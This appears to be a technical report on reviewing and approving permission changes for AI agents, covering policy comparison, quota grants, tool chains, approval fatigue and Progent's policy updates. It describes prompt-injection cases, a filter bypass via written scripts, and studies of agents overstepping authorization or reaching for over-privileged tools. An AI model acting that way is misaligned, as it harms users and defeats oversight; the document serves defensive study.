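The similarity score has the same weakness as any count of possible names. Suppose a change adds read access to every file, and the short pattern describes the new access as everything except `payroll/`. Names that start with `payroll/` make up less than one quadrillionth of all possible names, so the score would be very close to 1. With a threshold of 0.99, the tool would accept the pattern, and the approver wouldn't learn that the agent could now read the payroll files. Vatsa and colleagues recommend a threshold of exactly 1.0 for reviews where mistakes would be serious.

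Two patterns with a score of 1.0 could still differ on names longer than the length limit, which was 100 characters for AWS policies and 250 for Microsoft's and Google's. The limit applies only to the counting step, so the exact pattern is correct for names of any length. A team with deeply nested folders would need to raise the limit or use the exact pattern.

The summaries also describe only resources. For the report agent's original request, the pattern would match every file name but wouldn't show that the new method is delete. Vatsa and colleagues say the same approach could cover methods and conditions. Until it does, a reviewer can run the comparison once for each method and label each pattern with its method.

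## Changes that a comparison of allowed calls misses

The allowed set A(P) contains single calls, so comparing A(P) with A(P') assumes that whether a policy allows a call doesn't depend on what happened before it. Peng and Wu (2026) call such a policy stateless in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*. A rule that blocks any transfer above 10 credits is stateless because the call itself contains the amount. A rule that blocks transfers once a team has spent its daily budget is stateful because the result depends on earlier transfers.

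The solver comparison can handle a single counter, such as the report agent's 50 deletions per run, if the reviewer adds a variable for it. Several limited grants that cover the same call are harder to handle, because each call uses up one grant and leaves the others for later.

### Grants that run out

Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, present a policy language in which each grant can have a quota, a maximum number of uses. One of their examples starts with two grants and widens the first:

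```
before   1. delete B, once         2. delete A, once
after    1. delete A or B, once    2. delete A, once
```

For each call, Agenra goes through the grants in order and charges the first one that matches and has uses left. At the start of a task, both policies allow the agent to delete A and to delete B. The allowed sets are identical, so the permission delta is empty. But the policies treat sequences differently:

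| Sequence | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | both succeed | B fails |
| B, then A | both succeed | both succeed |
| A, then A | second fails | both succeed |
| B, then B | second fails | second fails |

After the change, deleting A uses up the first grant, the only one that covers B. The second grant remains, so the agent can delete A again. If the calls were payments, the agent could pay supplier A twice and then have no permission left to pay supplier B. A reviewer who tested the new policy by deleting B and then A would see nothing wrong.

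Agenra could avoid blocking B here by counting the first deletion of A against the second grant, but the agent could still delete A twice. No way of choosing grants works in every case, as Barth and Mitchell proved in 2006 for licenses that limit how often someone can play a song. Suppose one grant covers A or B, the other covers A or C, and each allows one use. The agent first deletes A. Counting that against the first grant rules out deleting B next, and counting it against the second rules out deleting C. The checker has to choose a grant before it's clear whether the agent will need to delete B or C.

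### Preserving workflows and preventing harm

A change to a stateful policy can break legitimate work, allow harmful work, or do both. Write W(P) for all the sequences of calls that policy P allows, and F for the sequences that nobody should be able to complete. A change preserves workflows if every old sequence still works, given the same results from the services involved:

W(P) ⊆ W(P')

The new policy is safe if it allows no forbidden sequence:

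W(P') ∩ F = ∅

Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues tested several changes to the two-grant policy against six required workflows: deleting A, deleting B, and deleting both in either order, using one batch call or two separate calls. The forbidden sequences included deleting either object twice.

| Change | Required workflows kept | Allows a forbidden sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Widen the first grant to A or B | 4 of 6 | yes |
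| Add another grant for A at the end | 6 of 6 | yes |
| Remove the grant for A | 1 of 6 | no |
| Swap the two original grants | 6 of 6 | no |

The reviewer has to check both that a change is safe and that it preserves every workflow, because neither implies the other. Adding a grant preserves every workflow but is unsafe, while removing one is safe but breaks five workflows.

In a more realistic case from the same paper, an agent looks up Alice's address and emails her the public parts of a private report once, with a person's approval. Raising the lookup quota to two lets the agent confirm the address before sending. Raising the send quota to two also preserves every workflow, but it lets the agent send a second email if someone approves it.

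To prove that a change preserves workflows, Agenra pairs the old policy's usage counts with the new policy's. For each pair, the new policy must allow every call the old one allows, and the resulting counts must also be paired. If such a pairing exists, the new policy can't block any sequence of calls that the old one allowed, however long. The widened grant fails this test after one step. Once the agent has deleted A, the old policy still allows it to delete B, but the new one doesn't.

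Some edits always have a valid pairing, such as raising a quota, adding grants at the end of the list, or swapping neighboring grants that never match the same call. For other edits, a program proposes a pairing and Lean checks it.

The researchers tried this on 51 changes, including all 24 orderings of a four-grant policy. Agenra certified all 21 changes that preserved workflows and none of the 30 that didn't. In timing tests on other policies, checking a change typically took between 70 and 142 milliseconds. Agenra also certified a real change that raised the free-message quota in Dyad, an open-source app builder, from five to ten. That result covers only successful messages within one quota period, because the model leaves out Dyad's refunds for failed messages and its quota resets.

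The researchers wrote the 51 changes themselves, so the perfect score doesn't show how often Agenra could certify the changes that real teams make. A change that Agenra fails to certify might not break anything.

Checking safety requires a separate search through possible sequences of events, and their number grows quickly with length. For the email agent, searching every sequence of up to six events took 66,575 steps and less than a second. Searching up to eight events took 12.3 million steps and about two and a half minutes, so this kind of search is practical only for short workflows.

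### Limits that several agents share

Agenra's proofs also assume that calls arrive one at a time. Peng and Wu give an example of what can happen when calls overlap. A team has spent 9 of its 10 credits, and two agents each request a 1-credit transfer. If the policy checks both requests before either transfer goes through, it counts only 9 credits as spent each time and allows both, which brings the team's total to 11 credits.

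Delegation can let agents exceed a limit. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that is allowed to buy one item and passes the job to two purchasing agents, each with permission to buy one. Together they can buy two items, but a comparison of allowed calls finds no expansion because neither can make a call that the first agent couldn't.

Retries can have the same effect. If a purchase times out, the agent may not know whether it went through, and trying again could buy a second item. Zhou and Zhang recommend keeping a shared record of the remaining quota, and checking and reserving quota in one indivisible step. They also recommend giving every retry the same identifier, so that a service that supports duplicate detection can recognize the retry.

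A reviewer can test a shared limit by leaving one unit of quota and sending two calls at the same time from different agents. Exactly one call should succeed. Repeating a successful call with its original identifier should not produce a second effect.

### A new method can complete a chain

Suppose an agent that can read private files gains permission to send messages. The delta contains only calls that send messages, but the agent can now send the contents of a private file to any recipient the new grant covers. A new read permission can create the same risk if the agent can already send messages.

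In an example from *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), an agent reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry figures from the web, summarizes both and emails the summary to a distribution list. The policy allows every call, but the email contains salary data meant only for internal use. The paper calls this permission laundering.

An attacker can exploit such a chain if the agent also reads text from outside. Invariant Labs (2025), a security research group, describes a "lethal trifecta" of exposure to untrusted instructions, access to sensitive data and a way to send data out. Its toxic flow analysis labels tools by properties such as trust and sensitivity, then searches the possible sequences of tools for dangerous ones. The consultancy Thoughtworks lists the method as an emerging technique in *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2025).

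A reviewer can run a similar test by listing what the new method makes possible together with the existing ones. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, provides a way to compute this. The reviewer first writes rules for what certain abilities make possible together:

```
rule 1   read web pages                         gives   attacker can steer the agent
rule 2   read private files AND send messages   gives   agent can leak private data
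rule 3   attacker can steer the agent
         AND agent can leak private data        gives   attacker can steal private data
```

The reviewer then starts with the agent's current methods, adds the result of every rule whose requirements they meet, and repeats until no rule adds anything. This final set is the closure, cl(M), of the methods M. The change adds

cl(M') ∖ cl(M)

where M' includes the new method. If the agent could already read web pages and private files, only rule 1 applied before the change. Permission to send messages triggers rule 2, and that result triggers rule 3. The delta therefore contains one new method and two new outcomes, including data theft.

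Checking each method separately would miss rule 2, because neither reading nor sending is enough by itself. Spera examined 900 multi-tool task sequences from public benchmarks and found that 42.6% included a step that required several abilities at once. Listing every combination soon becomes impractical, since an agent with 12 methods has 4,095 combinations that a thirteenth could join. Computing the closure avoids this because each rule needs to apply only once.

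The closure can find only the combinations that the rules describe, and some are easy to overlook. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a server with one tool that runs commands and another that writes files. The command tool rejects any command containing `rm`, which deletes files, but it doesn't inspect the scripts that a command runs. An agent can therefore write a script containing `rm` and run it. For an agent that already has the command tool, adding the file-writing tool removes the protection against deletion.

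Zha and colleagues scanned thousands of tool servers, and nearly a third of the potential flaws they reported involved chains of tools. They tested a small sample of these chains and confirmed almost all of them. The last tool could not produce the effect alone in any of the confirmed cases.

If the agent needs both halves of a dangerous chain, a designer can restrict where data may go instead of refusing the new method. Jiang and colleagues built a program that sits between the agent and its tools and records the permitted destinations of each piece of data. When the agent combines data, the result may go only where all of its ingredients may go:

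```
salary data    display to user
public news    display to user, send outside
summary        display to user
```

The program would display this summary but block an attempt to email it outside the company. In tests with five language models, it reduced the success rate of attacks from 25–68% to at most 4.8%, and the agents still completed at least 96% of legitimate tasks. The results depended heavily on how well someone had described the tools and data. In a separate test, the program blocked every attack when it used expert descriptions, but 27.3% when it used naive ones.

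### Chains across several agents

The two halves of a chain can also belong to different agents:

```
report agent   allow read on reports/*;  allow write on shared/*
mail agent     allow read on outbox/*;   allow send to any address
change         mail agent: allow read on shared/*
```

The change gives the mail agent access to one more folder, `shared/`. Neither agent alone can both read the private reports and send email. But the report agent can copy a report into `shared/`, where the mail agent can now read it and send it out.

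In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something the second can read. Two agents that can message each other directly get arrows in both directions, because even a simple reply can contain instructions. An agent's effective autonomy is its own capabilities plus those of every agent it can reach by following the arrows.

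In the example, the change adds an arrow from the report agent to the mail agent. The report agent's effective autonomy now includes sending email to any address, although nobody edited its policy.

Parisel's procedure then checks for three patterns:

- An agent can approve access for another agent that it can also influence.
- An agent can influence whoever approves its own access. For example, one agent requests a release and also writes the evidence that the approving agent reads.
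- One agent can influence another, and their effective autonomy spans two areas that the organization wants to keep apart.

Parisel recommends repeating the analysis whenever permissions, resources or approval steps change. A reviewer can run it on the policies before and after a proposed change, then look for new arrows, larger effective autonomy and new instances of the three patterns.

A large organization may have too many arrows to review, so Parisel keeps only those that connect distant or sensitive parts of it. The distance between two resources is

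d = F × 2^−(2D+1)

where D is the depth of the smallest organizational unit that contains both, counting the whole organization as 0. F ranges from 1 to 2 and increases with sensitivity. In Parisel's example, sensitive finance and engineering resources share a unit at depth 1. With F = 1.75, their distance is 1.75 ÷ 8, or about 0.22. Two resources within the same finance team share a unit at depth 3, so their distance is 1.75 ÷ 128, or about 0.014.

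When two agents share a resource, the model measures the largest distance between anything the first can write and anything the second can read. If this distance is below a threshold the organization chooses, the model drops the arrow between them. A high threshold can therefore hide a leak between neighboring teams. A reviewer with only a few agents can set the threshold to zero and keep every arrow.

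The analysis is deliberately cautious, so an arrow means that one agent might influence another, not necessarily control it. The model also ignores timing and the order of calls, and its distance measure doesn't distinguish reading a file from deleting it. Parisel demonstrates it on an invented organization, so the number of false alarms it would raise in a real one is unknown.

### Tools that do more than they declare

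Even an analysis of sequences and combinations depends on an accurate list of what each tool does. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues tried a batch tool whose registration, the description the checker relies on, listed fewer effects than the tool had. The checker allowed a call that made an undeclared deletion. Comparing policies could not have revealed this, because neither version of the policy contained the missing effect.

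Suppose the report agent requests the tool `archive_batch`, which is registered as copying a list of files to an archive. If the tool also deletes the originals, a grant on `reports/*` lets the agent delete all 400 reports, but the delta shows only a new way to copy them.

*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* found mismatches between description and code in 1,907 of 19,200 tools. In roughly 470 of those, about a quarter, the main problem was an undeclared side effect. The paper's example is a weather tool that also saves the city a user asked about, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service.

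A reviewer can reveal effects like these by running the tool and comparing what changes with what the registration declares:

1. List every effect the registration declares, including files, database records and network connections.
2. Start a fresh, isolated copy of the system with throwaway data. Include files that the tool should leave alone and a made-up secret that is easy to search for.
3. Record the state of the system, make one call, and record the state again. Log all network traffic during the call.
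4. Treat any change or connection missing from the list as an undeclared effect.
5. Reset the system and repeat with other inputs. For a batch tool, these should include an empty list, several files, the same file twice, and a list in which one file doesn't exist.

With `archive_batch`, the comparison in step 3 would show that the original files had disappeared.

Researchers have automated parts of this test. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) runs tools on prepared test files and compares the files they access with the scope implied by their descriptions. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) compares declared and observed network connections and plants fake secrets. In one test, a tool for inspecting its server's settings returned one of these secrets in text that the model would read.

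The reset in step 5 matters because an earlier call can change the result of a later one. *ProbeID* (2026) demonstrates this with a tool that adds to a running total with each call. Two identical calls give different answers even though the tool hasn't changed. Starting a new copy of the server for each test removes the difference.

A test can reveal only the effects that its inputs trigger. If the source code is available, the reviewer should also compare it with the registration, since the code may contain a deletion that happens only in rare cases. The program used in the 19,200-tool study makes this comparison with a language model and found 192 of 197 known mismatches. It reads only the project's own code, so it can miss effects in external libraries that a live test may catch.

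If neither check is possible, the reviewer can have the tool run under its own narrow role. For `archive_batch`, that role would allow only reading the reports and writing to the archive, so the storage service would block the undeclared deletions.

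## Presenting the change and deciding on it

By this point the reviewer has the added and removed calls, a count of the objects they reach and the results of any tests for side effects. The approver, often a different person, has to decide whether the agent should get the new access. People make a lot of mistakes when they compare policies by reading them, so handing the approver only the old and new policies would be an unreliable way to present the change.

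### How well people read a policy change

Vatsa and colleagues tested this with 41 graduate students and software engineers, who rated their experience with AWS's access-management service at about 3 out of 5. They did each task using the raw policy text, then repeated it with PolicySummarizer, which describes the allowed or changed calls as short patterns.

In the first task, participants audited a single policy with several narrow statements and one broad wildcard that opened every storage bucket. In the second, they compared two policies and listed the paths that the change added and removed. The two policies looked different but allowed the same requests, so the correct answer was "none" for both lists.

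| Question | Correct with raw text | Correct with PolicySummarizer |
|---|---|---|
| Which paths did the change add? | 18 of 41 (43.9%) | 39 of 41 (95.1%) |
| Which paths did it remove? | 16 of 41 (39.0%) | 38 of 41 (92.7%) |
| What does the audited policy allow? | 25 of 41 (61.0%) | 41 of 41 (100%) |
| Name one allowed path outside the reports bucket | 29 of 41 (70.7%) | 35 of 41 (85.4%) |

Everyone used the raw text first, because the tool would have given away the answers. Some of the improvement could therefore come from seeing the same policies twice. To estimate how much, Vatsa and colleagues took the last question in the table, where the improvement was small enough to be chance, and assumed that practice explained all of it. Twelve people had got that question wrong, and the number of correct answers rose by six, so practice would correct half of all errors. For the question about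 added paths, that would give

18 + 0.5 × 23 = 29.5

correct answers, compared with the 39 they observed. For removed paths it would give 28.5, compared with 38. This is a rough estimate because it applies a rate from 12 people on one question to quite different questions. A second group that read the raw text twice would have measured the effect directly.

The use of equivalent policies is a bigger limitation. When a change adds nothing, the tool lists nothing, and the participant only has to believe that result. As Vatsa and colleagues acknowledge, a program that checked whether the policies were equivalent would have done just as well. The study is good evidence that people see changes in a rewritten policy that aren't there, but weaker evidence that they would understand a long list of real additions.

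### Language models as policy readers

An approver could instead ask a language model to explain the change. The 2025 reasoning models that got only 59% to 68% of single access decisions right still wrote fluent explanations. Vatsa and colleagues had each model explain 587 AWS policies, write a new policy from each explanation without seeing the original, and then explain the new policy.

Depending on the reasoning model, 36.0% to 93.7% of the new policies were equivalent to the originals, but every model's explanations of the original and new policies were at least 90.7% similar. A model can therefore describe two policies in almost the same words even though they allow different requests, so an approver can't judge an explanation by how clear or consistent it sounds.

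Newer evidence comes from a related task, judging whether a user has authorized a particular action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a feature in which a model replaces the human approver. A version based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had approved it. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" hasn't approved a force-push, which can overwrite other people's work.

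This kind of check can also catch an excessive grant. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an employee asked Claude to set up read-only billing access, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. Auto mode detected the mismatch and blocked the action.

Neither result measures how accurately a newer model can read a policy. The approver should get the list of added calls from a solver and use a model only to make the list easier to read or to raise objections.

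### What the approver should see

A useful form puts what the request adds next to what the task needs. This one covers the report agent's original request:

| Field | Report agent's request |
|---|---|
| Added method | delete |
| Added resources | `*`: 192,000 files today, and every file created later |
| Environments | 12,000 of the files are in staging and 180,000 in production |
| Credential | not stated |
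| Time window | not stated |
| Removed calls | none |
| Worst-case witness | `delete` on `payroll/may.csv` in production |
| Stated need | delete 40 temporary files under `reports/tmp/` in staging, in less than two hours |
| Excess over the need | 191,960 deletions, of which 180,000 are in production |
| Undo options | the agent can recreate its temporary files; the team can rebuild staging; nightly backups restore all but the latest production changes |
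| Still to check | whether the agent's credential can also delete the backups |
| Expiry | none |

The excess is 99.98% of the request, which would be hard to guess from a one-line edit. The credential and time window entries are missing, which is reason enough to send the request back.

A solver can return any added call, so the reviewer has to search for the worst case deliberately. The reviewer can start with the most sensitive group of files, such as payroll in production, and query the solver for an added call in that group. If there is none, the reviewer moves on to the next most sensitive group. When the solver does return a call, the reviewer should also check that the file named in that call exists.

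The stated need should come from the person who assigned the task, because a justification written by the agent may be persuasive without being true. Anthropic removes Claude's messages from what the model behind auto mode reads, so that Claude can't argue for an action. When Anthropic included both those messages and tool results, the model got worse at catching agents that overstepped. A human approver can take a similar precaution by reading the computed fields before any explanation from the agent.

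### Would the agent use the excess?

The excess access matters even if the approver sees no reason for the agent to delete anything else, because agents often use more access than a task requires, especially after something goes wrong.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduced ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario gives the agent six tools that can each complete the task, three with ordinary privileges and three with more than the task needs. The ordinary tools sometimes fail with temporary errors, such as a lost connection. The benchmark counts a run as over-privileged if the agent uses a high-privilege tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

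Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%, while Qwen3-8B, a small open model, reached 64.9%. All of these now have successors. Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably help. It lowered the rate from 68.8% to 62.5% for one small model but raised it from 50.4% to 60.7% for another.

Failures made over-privileged choices more common. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool first in five scenarios, but it switched to a high-privilege tool in 13 scenarios after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two.

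In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran all 544 scenarios on eight models. Two Qwen models used a high-privilege tool in 8.1% and 6.1% of scenarios when every tool worked, but in 70.4% and 87.7% when the first call to each ordinary tool failed. The PocketOS agent similarly looked for another token only after it hit a credential problem.

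The rerun also showed that the benchmark's main measure can be too lenient. It doesn't count cases where an agent tries each ordinary tool once and then uses a high-privilege one, even though retrying an ordinary tool would have worked. The model Kimi K2.5 scored 18.0% on the main measure but used a high-privilege tool at some point in 87.3% of scenarios.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues then labeled each tool with its privilege level. On most models, the labels mainly delayed the use of high-privilege tools. When the researchers also told the agent to prefer the least privilege, Qwen3.5-397B completed 51.1% of scenarios without using a high-privilege tool, up from 18.8%. Labels and instructions are easy to add, but they don't make a broad grant of tool access safe.

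The agents in ToolPrivBench chose among tools they were allowed to use. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents stay within the user's instructions when nothing technical stops them. The team, from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina, developed 286 tasks from 44 real cases of agents overstepping. In one task, the user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum. The agent can read the forum without posting, but it can also publish the user's code in a reply.

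The researchers ran every task with four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three agent programs, 6,864 runs in total. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of the runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations, and higher reasoning effort made almost no difference overall.

In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5% of runs) than when the task contained a malicious instruction (17.6%). Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped less often, in 14.0% of runs compared with 21.6%. This doesn't prove that asking prevented violations, because the agents chose when to ask.

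Zhang and colleagues conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one of them. That conclusion is too strong for everyday work, because they built every task around a situation that invites overstepping. But they looked only for violations they had defined in advance, so they could have missed others. Their result is more useful as evidence that overstepping is common in such situations than as an estimate of how often a particular agent will overstep.

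Reports from users also suggest that agents overstep more often than they ask unnecessary questions. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) found that 7.5% of user-reported failures involved actions outside the task's intended scope, while 1.2% involved unnecessary requests for permission or input. However, people may be less likely to report an unnecessary question.

A small risk per run adds up when access lasts a long time. If each run has a probability p of using the excess, the chance that at least one of n independent runs does so is

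1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the report agent runs every night for 90 days and has a 1% chance of deleting something unneeded on each run, the chance that it does so at least once is about 60%. Nobody has measured the real rate for this agent, and the runs may not be fully independent because conditions could be similar on different nights. But for a long-lived grant, the approver should assume that the agent will eventually use some of the excess access, and should judge the request by the damage that could follow.

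### Accepting, narrowing or refusing

The approver has four options:

| Decision | When to choose it | Example for the report agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The added calls match the need, and the team can tolerate the worst of them | read one more folder that the report uses |
| Accept narrowed | A smaller grant would meet the need | delete only under `reports/tmp/` in staging |
| Accept once | The need is a single call or run, or nobody could undo a mistake | email one report to an outside auditor |
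| Refuse | No task needs the access, or no version of the grant has a tolerable worst case | edit its own policy |

The approver should postpone the decision if an important fact is missing, for example because the solver returned "unknown" or nobody has tested a tool for side effects.

The report agent's original request calls for the second option:

```
allow delete on reports/tmp/* in staging, at most 50 files per run
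credential   storage token that works only in staging
expires      two hours after the grant starts
```

Today, this grant matches only the 40 files the task needs to delete. If the agent turns out to need the same clean-up every night, the team can open a two-hour window each night instead of one 90-day window.

Narrowing a request creates a new proposed policy, so the reviewer has to run the comparison again. Otherwise, a mistake such as `reports/tmp*`, which also matches `reports/tmp-archive/`, would grant access that nobody had reviewed.

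Microsoft describes a common pattern in which small decisions lead to far too much access. A team gives an agent a broad Reader role because it is quick to set up and the job seems to involve only reading. Later, the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, so it grants broader access than it intended without rethinking the role.

At the first decision, the approver could have approved read access to only the resources the agent had to inspect. At the second, the approver should ask which repairs the agent will make and which calls they require. Microsoft recommends separate roles for reading and writing. The team can then activate the write role only for the repair and have it expire automatically afterwards. Microsoft also recommends extra approval for deleting or exporting data and for changing permissions.

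A refusal should include a reason and, if possible, a smaller request that the approver would accept. Similarly, when auto mode blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach rather than a way around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, a person has to step in.

### Tying approval to exact versions

Policies can change between the approval and the moment the team applies the edit. Suppose the temporary folder contains files that the company must keep for a court case:

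```
before   allow read, list on reports/*;  deny delete on reports/tmp/legal/*
edit     add  allow delete on reports/tmp/*
```

The approver accepts the edit because the deny rule protects the legal files. An hour later, another administrator removes the deny rule. If the team then applies the approved edit, the agent will be able to delete the legal files, even though the text of the edit hasn't changed. The approval therefore has to cover the complete policies before and after the change.

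*Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at MewDesign, a company that uses coding agents to develop its design product. Each approval is a record of who approved which action, on which target and version, within what scope and when. An approval works only once, so the record also shows whether an agent has already used it. An approval for the test environment never covers production. Before an important step, the system compares the record with the current state and stops if anything important has changed.

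Five proposed code changes reached the stage where the system tied approval for a test release to an exact version. Three went on to release, and two stopped before the team merged them. In one case, someone added a commit after the approval, and the system voided both the approval and the old test results. This is a small sample from one company, and Pang and colleagues note that someone could still make a change between the check and the action.

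*Beyond Object Validation* (2026) adds that an approval should identify the kind of decision. For example, someone who confirms that a report's formulas are correct hasn't agreed to send the report to a customer.

Checking only the file that the approver saw can miss important changes. In *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, Hossen (2026) studied 20 public code repositories in which a main file relies on others. For example, a deployment file may contain a command to set up cloud services, while separate files determine those services' permissions. Of 542 commits that changed a file the run reads, 296 (54.6%) left the main file untouched, so an approval tied only to that file would have remained valid after all 296.

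In one demonstration, Hossen edited a secondary file to give a deployed role permission to write to a storage bucket. In another, a one-line edit reduced the human approvals required for high-risk changes from one to zero. Both edits passed a check of the main file.

Hossen proposes tying the approval to every repository file that the run is configured to read. The system computes a digest of those files, a short code that changes whenever any of them changes. Across 5,251 commits, this would have required a new approval after about one in ten, compared with every commit if the approval were tied to the whole repository. Hossen chose repositories that split their instructions across files, so the 54.6% figure doesn't apply to repositories in general.

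Listing the right files is the hard part. The two coding agents that Hossen tested calculated the digest correctly in 61 of 62 records but chose up to five different sets of files for the same task. Two records for a cloud deployment left out every file that defined the cloud services. Hossen therefore recommends that the checking program calculate the digest and not rely on the agent for the list of files. The program could use the inputs that the deployment tool logs, or a list that the team keeps in the repository.

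For the report agent, the approval record could look like this:

```
decision      accept narrowed
approver      storage team lead
before        policy version 14, with its digest
after         policy version 15, with its digest
also bound    role definitions, hooks and tool versions, with one digest for all
scope         delete on reports/tmp/*, staging, at most 50 files per run
valid         two hours after the grant starts
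```

Just before applying version 15, the system recomputes all three digests. If any digest doesn't match, the approval is void and the reviewer has to run the comparison again. If they all match, the system should install the exact copy it checked, so that nobody can edit the policy between the check and the installation.

### Approval fatigue

Careful forms won't help if approvers stop reading them. In its account of building auto mode, Anthropic wrote that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. It announced the feature on 24 March in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and by August it was reporting an acceptance rate of 97%.

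A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Suppose 10 of 1,000 permission requests are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would accept the other 990, for a rate of 99%. Someone who clicked "yes" every time would have a rate of 100%, only one percentage point higher, despite catching none of the dangerous requests. Telling the two reviewers apart requires measuring how often each accepts a dangerous request.

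In an Anthropic study with 1,053 paid testers, one permission prompt partway through a coding session showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which fits with people getting tired of prompts. Even if cutting the number of prompts restored everyone to the early rate, they would still miss about 83% of the dangerous commands, so the information in each prompt probably matters as well as the number of prompts.

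Anthropic published these results to support making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose from a mistake. The study tested ordinary permission prompts, so it doesn't show how people would respond to a form that lists the worst case and the number of unneeded calls.

People look more closely at some decisions than others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, compared with 3% of permission prompts. They may reject many of those plans because they prefer a different solution, not because they see a danger, but they don't accept everything Claude presents.

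Tired users also make permanent changes to avoid further prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own rule to allow shell commands. Many of these rules were as broad as `Bash(python:*)`, which lets the agent run any Python program it writes. A user who adds such a rule to get past one prompt approves a very large expansion of the agent's access without seeing what it adds.

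### Sending people only the expansions

A team can reduce the number of approval requests by sending people only the changes that allow at least one new call. Progent already works this way, narrowing a policy automatically but requiring approval to expand it. An equivalent rewrite or a narrowing gives the agent no new access, so a solver can clear it without an approver. The team should still test whether a narrowing breaks necessary work.

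This would have spared participants in the PolicySummarizer study the comparison that most of them got wrong when they used the raw text. Vatsa and colleagues compared artificially altered policies with their originals. Of the 520 changes that the solver could analyze, 174 added no calls, so about a third wouldn't have needed an approver.

Fewer prompts don't necessarily lead to better decisions. Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its assigned task. Some participants decided whether to approve each action. Others first set standing rules to allow, forbid or ask about four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

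The standing rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. But participants who used them had a blocking rate for unneeded actions 20.1 percentage points lower than participants who reviewed every action. The participants with standing rules set 81% of them to "ask", which left most decisions for later, and then approved 66.8% of the unneeded actions they saw. Participants who reviewed every action approved 40.3%.

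Unlike Yan's standing rules, filtering out changes that add nothing hides no expansion from the approver. It still depends on the approver reading the remaining changes. The prompts in Yan's study described the action in plain language, including any data, recipient or amount involved. Showing whether the task required the action might have helped, though Yan didn't test that.

A team can borrow Anthropic's method to measure how well its approvers review requests, by occasionally adding a test request with a large, obvious excess, such as permission to delete anything in production for a job that only reads reports. The system must never apply the test request, even if an approver accepts it. The share of test requests that approvers reject measures the quality of review better than the overall acceptance rate does.

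## When an agent asks for wider access during a task

The report agent's need to delete temporary files was predictable, so the team could review the request before the agent started. Other needs appear only during the work. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who asks an agent to find out why a service keeps crashing and fix it. The first policy lets the agent read the source code and run tests. The agent discovers that the crash happens only in production and that the evidence is in `/var/log/myservice/error.log`, which it has no permission to read. Until it reads that log, nobody can tell which other files it will need.

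Granting an agent everything it might need at the start would leave most of that access unused and open to misuse. Surapani and colleagues recommend issuing authority only when a specific action requires it. The agent starts with a credential that only proves its identity, and it gets the authority to act after the system checks the user, the policy and the proposed call.

An outsider may have written the text that shows the agent needs wider access. *Trident* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to handle a caterer's email, including paying the invoice. The email contains a real invoice and a line from an attacker saying that the caterer's bank details have changed. Both lead the agent to request the same permission, to send a payment. Xiang and colleagues call this a security paradox, because a policy that adapts to outside data also gives outsiders a way to influence it.

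The risk depends on how much the user specified. "Send an email to Jane telling her I'll be 15 minutes late" specifies every action in advance. If the user instead says "Do what Jane's email says", the email determines the actions, and according to *Trident*, no policy can always separate the user's intent from an attacker's.

### How Progent updates a policy

Progent, the tool-call checker introduced at the start, lets a language model propose policy changes but doesn't let it approve them. It works as follows:

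1. Before the agent starts, the model reads the user's request and the list of tools, and drafts the first policy. It hasn't seen any outside text yet.
2. The checker compares each call the agent proposes with the current policy. If it blocks a call, the agent gets the reason and a suggestion to try another way.
3. After each call, the model decides whether the result might require a policy change. It sees the request, the tools and the call, but not the result, so planted text in the result can't influence this decision.
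4. If a change might be necessary, the model reads the result and drafts a new policy.
5. An SMT solver compares the draft with the current policy. Progent applies a narrowing immediately and sends an expansion to an approver.

The blocked attempt to forward an inbox, described earlier, comes from a longer example by Shi and colleagues. The user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from `alice@gmail.com` with the subject "TODOs for the week". The policy then goes through five versions:

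| Policy | What the agent has learned | Change to the policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | only the user's request | allow `search_emails` for that sender and subject | first policy |
| P2 | the email asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack | add `read_emails`, `get_slack_info` and `send_slack_msg` | expansion, needs approval |
| P3 | the user's Slack name is `alice` | limit `send_slack_msg` to `alice` | narrowing, applied at once |
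| P4 | the recent emails, one of which tells the agent to forward the inbox to an attacker | none | same as P3 |
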